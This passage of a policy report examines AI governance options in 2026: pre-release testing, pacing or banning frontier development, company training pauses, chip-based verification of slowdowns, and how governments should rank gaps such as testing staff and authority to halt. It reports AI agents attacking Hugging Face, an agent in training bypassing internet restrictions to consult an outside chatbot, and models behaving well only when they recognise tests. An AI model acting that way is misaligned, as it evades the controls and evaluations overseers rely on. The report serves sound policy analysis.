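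Bullock may think the time for rules has come. By the end of November, seven months after the essay, he was calling for a strong federal bill with binding requirements, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026). His call is consistent with the strategy, which always allowed for rules later. But the United States did little of the preparation in those seven months, and its testing centre lost staff.

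### Test before release

By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. He cited Mythos Preview's hacking ability and proposed regulating frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified outside body would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. The testers could be officials or private organisations that the government licenses and inspects.

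Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, don't think judging models one at a time can work, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model could become. Common Dreams quotes their warning that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". The previous sections support part of this criticism, since passing a test is much weaker evidence than failing one. But a rule that blocked only models that failed would still have been useful in 2026, when tests found real hacking abilities.

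Aviation regulation also began before knowledge was complete. Congress passed the first federal air safety law in 1926, partly because the industry wanted one, and officials learned much of what they now know from crashes. The comparison with AI is weakest on this last point, because a crash kills the people on one aircraft and investigators can study the wreckage, whereas the first serious failure of a superhuman AI might leave nobody able to learn from it.

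Another danger is capture, in which companies end up controlling their regulator. The FAA let Boeing do much of the certification work on its own 737 MAX, two of which later crashed, killing 346 people. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that rules suited to companies with many lawyers let established firms write the rules and shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He adds that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control it. That isn't quite fair, since the June essay asks for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A high computing threshold also exempts most start-ups, but not those trying to catch up with the leaders.

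Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence for the worry about capture. Bullock points out that the only federal bill it has promoted was its own draft, which would limit both state laws and the government's power to stop a model. But in November, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states are free to exceed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He also promised to make such legislation a top priority. Whether Anthropic backs a strong bill in the new Congress will show which of the two reflects the company's position.

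Licensing can also delay good products. Amodei complains that drug regulators typically take seven or eight years to approve a medicine, and fears that AI-designed drugs will overwhelm the regulators. If AI models had to wait that long, licensing would amount to a ban. A workable law would therefore need deadlines and enough testers to meet them.

### Slow down or stop

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that safe development needs three abilities: making new capabilities safe, tracking how risky they are, and holding development back when safety requires it, which he calls "capability restraint". Restraint matters most when the other two abilities are lagging.

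Pacing is the mildest option. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them. He says he changed his mind because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents, with no worse intentions, could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

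Amodei thinks the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Researchers now have plenty to study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The case for pacing depends on this claim. It is plausible for faults that present models already show, but success in fixing those may not carry over to work that no human can judge, as the previous section explained.

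*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal speed limit on AI development. According to Freedom Bunker, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already waits 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. The table supports this comparison, but it shows the largest possible effect because it assumes that each model needs its predecessor's help from the start.

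| Time to build each model without a wait | With 14 days | With 60 to 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 180 days | 194 days (8% longer) | 240 to 270 days (33% to 50% longer) |
| 30 days | 44 days (47% longer) | 90 to 120 days (3 to 4 times as long) |

The proposed waiting periods would have little effect at the ordinary pace of AI development, but a large one once AI is building its successors in weeks. Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, still considers them too short. He told TechCrunch that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating" from its present rate.

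Others want a ban. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments shouldn't wait for another warning shot.

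The reason for going this far is that some mistakes can't be corrected. If a government wrongly allows superintelligence, it may never get another chance to decide. It can lift a needless ban and get the benefits later, though people will have died of diseases that AI might have cured. Paul Christiano, formerly head of safety at the US testing centre, thinks that if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be about even. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says he would probably slow down now to put in place the security and governance needed to slow down sharply later.

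A ban that ends only when scientists agree superintelligence is safe would be hard to lift, because they can hardly agree on that if nobody may build it. They would have to rely on studying weaker systems and developing better theory, which might take decades. If they never reached agreement, the ban would be permanent.

Politicians most often object that China could catch up. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a one-year American pause could erase it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would protect the lead with tighter chip export controls, better security against theft, and measures to stop rivals from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than it looks, because a country that is good at catching up may not be good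 at advancing without a leader to follow.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", citing authoritarian states, the benefits of AI, and his belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that bound every country. This is a good question because if he said no, China could not be his main reason for objecting.

Both bans and pacing could concentrate power. Whoever decides which companies may train large models also controls who gets the most powerful technology, and a government might exempt its own military. Supporters of a ban can answer that a race also concentrates power, in whichever company or country wins it. An international ban would have to cover governments' own projects to avoid concentrating power in their hands.

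### What the company pauses achieved

| When (2026) | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | About two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and some riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training |
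| September | OpenAI | All other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it trusted new safeguards |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

The first two rows come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and The Indian Express's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. The third comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

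These pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop expensive work at short notice and survive commercially. OpenAI's August pause also gave it time to tighten security before it released Astra. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of its November delay, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

The August pause didn't solve the underlying problem. On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training bypassed the company's internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI then announced the broader September pause. Each company chose what to stop and when to restart, and no outsider had the authority to overrule them.

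The pauses also didn't bind rivals. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. According to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing frontier models, and Anthropic released two in the same month it delayed its next training run. Both companies said they meant to slow the pace, not stop.

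It's unclear how much research slowed. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, whose company signed the White House accord, said research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. Holding them back would protect people from misuse but leave the most capable models running inside the companies, where most laws don't apply. Embedded evaluators could check whether research had really slowed, but Mowshowitz writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them the full access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

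Amodei wants the companies to agree on common limits, which would remove the disadvantage of adopting limits first. But American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, and he accepts that some forms of coordination would need government help.

### Checking a slowdown across borders

Before two countries could trust each other to slow down, each would need to know where the other's large data centres were and whether they were training models or just running them. Each would also need a way to find undeclared sites, and both would have to allow these checks without exposing military or commercial secrets.

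Chips are the most promising thing to count. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40% of that capacity. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would need about 29,000 of these chips running for 100 days. Inspectors who visited every large site every three months would see each such run at least once. The electricity supply and cooling equipment for that many chips are also hard to hide from satellites.

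Kapoor and Narayanan are therefore only partly right that AI has no physical bottleneck. The knowledge spreads easily, but the hardware for a frontier model comes from a handful of suppliers. This limit weakens over time. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third of its previous level each year, the same model would need only about 1,100 chips after three years. Methods would probably improve more slowly during a real pause, because researchers need computing power to test new ones.

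In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed building a ten-year pause into AI hardware. William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday explain the idea in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (Nautilus). Manufacturers would switch from chips that can train new models to "inference-only" chips, which could run existing models efficiently but would lack some of the operations that training needs. Manufacturers could also restrict the chips to approved models. People could keep using AI, so the pause would cost much less than shutting down data centres.

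Someone would still have to account for existing training chips. Even a small hidden stock could support more training than its size suggests, because much of the computing in reinforcement learning consists of a model making attempts, which inference-only chips can do. People could also still use existing models to look for better training methods to use after the pause.

Some of the technology needed to verify international rules on AI is immature. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues found that states could eventually check rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. But engineers still had to build some of these technologies and test them against people trying to cheat. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz writes that Boaz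 Barak, an OpenAI researcher who wants a cap on the pace of AI progress, doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

Embedded evaluators could check compliance with much more detailed rules than satellites can, but China and the United States would both have to let foreigners into their AI companies. Neither seems close to agreeing. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to "curb China's AI development". Trump refused just as firmly, although the two governments have since agreed to talk about AI incidents.

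Verification can be imperfect as long as it catches a cheating country before that country gains a decisive lead. By that standard, a limit on new training chips or very large data centres might be enforceable within a few years, if both governments wanted one. A limit on how fast capabilities grow would be much harder to check, because inspectors would have to test unreleased models inside the other country's companies.

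## Which gaps should be closed first?

Governments have limited money, few technical staff and little time to pass new laws, so they need a way to choose between remedies that differ widely in difficulty. Deciding who leads the government's response to an AI emergency might take one memo, while an enforceable limit on AI chips would take years to build and need the consent of both the United States and China.

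### Four criteria

How long a remedy takes to build determines the latest date at which work on it can start:

latest start = date needed − time to build

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A government that wanted a law in place by then could start as late as March 2027 if it moved as fast as California did with SB 53. If it took as long as the EU did with the AI Act, it would have needed to start in November 2022. Slow remedies therefore have to start early, even though they will produce nothing for years.

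Closing a gap is also more urgent when many other remedies depend on it, because a delay then delays them all. For example, a power to halt dangerous models is of little use if nobody can tell officials which models are dangerous.

A good remedy should also help whether AI advances quickly or slowly. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) lists shortages of energy, chips and high-quality data among the things that could slow progress before 2030, although a sharp acceleration is also possible. Hiring people who can test models is safer than a remedy that helps only if superhuman AI arrives in 2028, because present models already break into computer networks.

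The last criterion is whether anyone could undo the harm. Governments can learn from mistakes they can correct, such as a breach that exposes statistics. They can't recall a model's weights after a developer has published them, or regain control of an AI system that has permanently escaped it. Protection against permanent harm therefore has to be in place before the first case.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, set similar tests for policies on automated AI research. They want policies to target serious and irreversible harms, and to be worth having even if the danger proves unlikely. They also say a policy shouldn't put cautious companies at a disadvantage, slow the spread of existing AI, or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. The risk of misuse is a good reason to be careful about granting powers to halt a model, but it hardly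 applies to hiring testers.

### Why the weakest step matters most

If a model becomes dangerous during training, the developer has to notice, the government has to hear about it, and someone has to judge how serious it is. An official with legal authority then has to decide to stop the model, and someone has to carry out the order in time. Suppose, for illustration, that these five steps are independent, and that four of them each have an 80% chance of success and one has a 20% chance.

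| Improvement | Chance that all five steps succeed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 8% |
| Make one strong step perfect | 0.8³ × 0.2 = 10% |
| Make all four strong steps perfect | 20% |
| Raise the weak step from 20% to 25% | 0.8⁴ × 0.25 = 10% |
| Raise the weak step from 20% to 80% | 0.8⁵ = 33% |

Raising the weak step from 20% to 25% helps as much as raising a strong one from 80% to 100%, because both multiply the overall chance by 1.25. Adding a second route around the weak step also helps. If officials have a 20% chance of hearing about a danger from the company and an independent 20% chance of hearing about it from a whistleblower, they have a 36% chance of hearing from at least one, and the overall chance rises to 15%.

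In practice, the steps wouldn't be independent, because a government with good technical staff would probably be better at several of them. But the chance that all five succeed can't be higher than the chance that the weakest one does, so in this example it can't exceed 20% until someone improves that step.

The weakest step differs from one danger to another. In the Medicare breach, it was detection, since OpenAI took 54 days to find out what its model had done. For a dangerous training run, it is legal authority, since hardly any government could order a halt. Governments may also be improving the wrong steps. In the 24-country assessment described earlier, far more countries had good arrangements for setting standards than for controlling deployment.

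### A pilot study of what governments would need

Mengesha and colleagues tried to identify which government capabilities would help in the widest range of AI crises. They wrote 28 scenarios covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks, chosen for variety rather than likelihood. They listed 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing AI systems already in use. For each capability in each scenario, they asked whether a government would need the capability, whether the government could improvise it, and whether anything else could replace it. They then rated how much the capability would help and how much damage using it would do.

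Organising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most methods. But when the researchers counted only capabilities that could alter the course of a crisis without severe side effects, organising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing deployed AI in 32%. For 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated, they judged that governments couldn't improvise the capability in most of the scenarios that needed it.

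Loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 at once. If each of those 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, all of them would work only 28% of the time, so a government that built most of them well could still fail.

However, the pilot's ranking provides almost no basis for setting priorities. The researchers rated only a fifth of their capabilities, at most twice each, and did so themselves instead of asking a panel of experts. Any of the 52 they didn't rate might belong at the top. The figure of 12 also depends partly on how they define "necessary", since a capability counts if the response would fail without other measures that depend on it. Mengesha and colleagues call their results illustrative. The method is more useful than the numbers, and a government could repeat it with outside experts, though full coverage would mean assessing 1,820 pairs of capability and scenario.

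### What two expert panels thought

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about which AI risks matter most. The survey ran from September to November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds, the experts estimated how much harm each of 24 risks would cause by 2030, first if nobody took further precautions and then if governments and organisations took practical, affordable ones.

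| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 without further precautions | With practical precautions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |
| AI pursuing the wrong goals | 17% | 9% |

The experts expected affordable precautions to roughly halve these chances. They assigned most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI, but judged users and the public to be the most exposed. This supports putting duties on developers instead of leaving people to protect themselves.

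The percentages are probably too high as forecasts. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and the panel wasn't chosen for skill at forecasting. "Catastrophe" also covered both a million deaths and a $100 billion loss, which is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output.

A bigger limitation for setting priorities is that Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which precautions would work. They didn't define "practical" precautions, so one expert may have pictured better testing and another a new treaty. The estimates for the gravest risks fell most, but this may be only because they started higher. The survey is much better evidence about which dangers deserve attention than about which remedies to choose.

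Experts on the European panel of Ojanen and colleagues rated six ways to keep the EU's AI rules effective as technology changes. Money and staff for enforcement ranked first, and 12 of the 18 respondents called them very important. Regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trial schemes for new technology, ranked last. Four-fifths of the second-round panel opposed continuing to rely on industry self-regulation.

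That is some support for hiring officials before refining the rules. But the second round included only one person from industry, and the panel was more worried about the power of large companies than about the safety of advanced models. The policies the panel considered most desirable also tended to be the ones it considered least likely. In the first round, 86% thought strong global institutions for governing AI were desirable, but only 28% expected to see them by 2030. Putting a world AI agency first may therefore achieve little this decade.

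### Where three priority lists agree

Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, make 23 recommendations to American policymakers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is for people who fund or do research. Kapoor and Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientists who see AI as a normal technology, criticize new restrictions and would put resilience first.

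| Measure | Fist and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | Kapoor and Narayanan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check orders for dangerous DNA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Find and repair software flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test models | A much larger public testing centre | Tests that work even when models recognise them | Voluntary tests before release |
| Oversee automated AI research | Company disclosures and risk guidelines | Ways to check AI that supervises other AI | No specific proposal |
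| Restrict dangerous development | Prepare thresholds, but don't apply them yet | Define "red lines", without proposing a law | Doubt that restrictions would last |

The three groups' agreement on DNA orders and software flaws is notable because they disagree about how dangerous AI is likely to be. Repairing software is urgent because Fist and colleagues expect Chinese organisations to have a model with Mythos's capabilities by about the end of 2026. Governments can fund both measures without first deciding how to regulate frontier models.

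The Singapore list has the widest backing, with over 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from AI companies in the United States and China. But it doesn't rank its priorities. Its first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), combined existing research agendas into points of broad agreement, a process that tends to leave out contested ones.

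Fist and colleagues focus more than the other two on proving how a country is using its AI chips. Governments would need such proof for any agreement to slow development. They write that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on the technology to provide it. Fist and colleagues also want the United States to extend its lead over China by tightening chip exports, whereas the Singapore group emphasises sharing research.

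### Seven gaps compared

No one has tested which gaps governments should close first. The table applies the four criteria to seven candidates, and its entries are judgments based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Gap | Time to close it | What depends on it | Useful under which forecasts? | Could the harm be undone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public testing staff | Months to fund, years to train fully | Reading reports, judging models, justifying a halt | Both | Often not |
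| Sight of internal deployment | About a year by law, less if companies agree | Tests and orders covering unreleased models | Mainly fast | Often not |
| Authority to halt | One to five years | Enforcing what testers find | Mainly fast | Often not |
| Incident reporting | Months for a pilot, about a year by law | Warnings to others and better rules | Both | Usually, so far |
| Emergency planning | Weeks to name a leader, months for drills | A quick response when prevention fails | Both | Sometimes, if the response is quick |
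| Dependable evaluations | Years | Thresholds, safety cases and alignment research | Both | Often not |
| Alignment beyond human checking | Unknown | Any safe use of superhuman AI | Both, if finished in time | No |

Governments could put the first five in place within a year or two if they had the political will. They should hire public testing staff first. Without them, incident reports go to people who can't interpret them, and governments deciding whether to halt a model have to rely on the developer's own account of it. Hiring also requires only money and recruiters, unlike creating a new legal power.

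Fist and colleagues want Congress to give the Commerce Department's testing centre at least $84 million a year. Their institute earlier proposed a staff of 184, or about 30 people for each of the six companies that signed the White House accord. At the same cost per person, the centre's present $10 million would pay for about 22 people, or fewer than four per company. The extra $74 million would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss by about 1 in 1,350. That reduction would be modest even if the Delphi panel's estimates were ten times too high. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggests adding the money to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill, because presidents find such bills hard to veto.

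The centre needs autonomy as well as money to be effective. Fist and colleagues consider autonomy more important than size, and want the centre to have staff working inside the companies and a direct line to a senior official. If politicians could edit its findings, a bigger centre could be worse than a small one, because people would trust it more.

The second priority is visibility into how AI companies use their models internally, because outsiders might not notice if automated research began to accelerate sharply. Officials who knew could prepare defences and warn other governments even before they had the power to intervene. Congress could start without a new law. Wiblin proposes making company staff answer questions under oath about the models they are training, how much computing power these use, and any safety test results that were too embarrassing to publish.

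Authority to halt comes third because officials without testers or information would either never use the power or risk using it on the wrong model. Companies have also acted on some warnings themselves, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. There is still a strong case for putting authority to halt first, since it is the weakest step for many dangers and better testing can't make up for it if a company ignores the results. For anyone who expects a leading company to carry on after a clear warning, this gap belongs at the top.

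Lawmakers should draft the power now in any case. Wiblin thinks a shocking incident could make politicians 10 or 100 times more willing to act. He also expects that the legislators who join the debate then will know much less about AI, and that the public will be angry enough to want companies punished. A bill written in those weeks might give officials far too much power or target the wrong thing, so it would be safer to have one that experts had already debated for a year.

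Incident reporting ranks fourth because reports usually arrive after something has gone wrong, and most of the damage so far has been repairable. But this gap is among the easiest to start closing. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a small international pilot, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Countries would agree on categories of incident and what to share about each, then work out how to exchange the information securely. The pilot could include near misses that existing laws don't cover, and it wouldn't need a new international body.

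Shared incident reporting also has unusually broad support. In September, more than 20 world leaders called for shared reporting of serious incidents and compulsory testing before release, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. Neither the pilot nor the leaders' statement binds any company. Still, agreeing on categories of incidents would be progress, because developers now decide for themselves what counts as one.

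Emergency planning comes fifth because a plan can limit the damage but can't prevent the emergency, and few of the other remedies depend on it. But it needn't wait, because choosing a lead agency and updating a list of phone numbers would take a few officials a few weeks, and wouldn't compete with the other remedies for scarce specialists or time in Congress.

### Research that can't wait its turn

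Work on dependable evaluations and alignment needs to start alongside the quick remedies, because nobody knows how long either will take. It may already be too late to finish in time. If superhuman AI arrives in 2028, alignment research begun today might not be done by then. That would be a reason to slow AI development while still starting the research now.

If a funder had to choose, evaluations should come slightly ahead. Researchers can't tell whether an alignment method works on a capable model if the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues therefore prioritise tests that remain reliable on such models, along with secure access for independent testers. They also want research on how to verify AI systems that supervise other AI, since developers now use AI for much of their safety work.

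There is a good argument for giving alignment a larger share of the money. A perfect test could show that a superhuman model was unsafe without showing how to make a safe one. Companies also have a reason to build tests, because customers want agents that work, but they have less reason to solve problems that will appear only in models they haven't built. Public money would therefore probably make more difference in alignment, once researchers have tests good enough to measure their progress.

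Research can't replace the quick remedies. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them. A better containment method won't help if a company leaves its test environment connected to the internet by mistake.

### If superhuman AI is twenty years away

The order changes if superhuman AI won't arrive until about 2046. Governments would then have time to close all seven gaps, so they should prioritize the work that gains most from an early start.

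| Gap | Order if superhuman AI may arrive by 2030 | Order if it is twenty years away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public testing staff | 1 | 2 |
| Sight of internal deployment | 2 | 6 |
| Authority to halt | 3 | 7 |
| Incident reporting | 4 | 1 |
| Emergency planning | 5 | 5 |
| Dependable evaluations | Start now, alongside the others | 3 |
| Alignment beyond human checking | Start now, alongside the others | 4 |

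If superhuman AI is two decades away, incident reporting should come first, because nobody can later collect records that companies never kept. Two decades of reports would show lawmakers which failures recur and which precautions work, as accident reports did for aviation. Research would have time to mature, but methods designed for today's models might not suit those of the 2040s, so funders should spend more on theory and on training researchers, and less on fixing the faults of particular models.

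Authority to halt becomes the lowest priority. Lawmakers could wait until 2041 to start on a law even if it took five years, and by then they would know much more about what to put in it. A power granted now could be misused for two decades before anyone needed it for superhuman AI. Visibility into internal deployment also becomes less urgent, since slower progress would probably narrow the gap between companies' internal models and the ones outsiders can test.

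This order assumes that nothing terrible happens before superhuman AI arrives. A model far short of that level might still help someone start a pandemic, and a government that took this danger seriously would want the power to block releases in place much sooner than 2041. It would need testing staff in either case. They come first or second in both columns, so a government that doesn't know which forecast to believe can start by hiring them.
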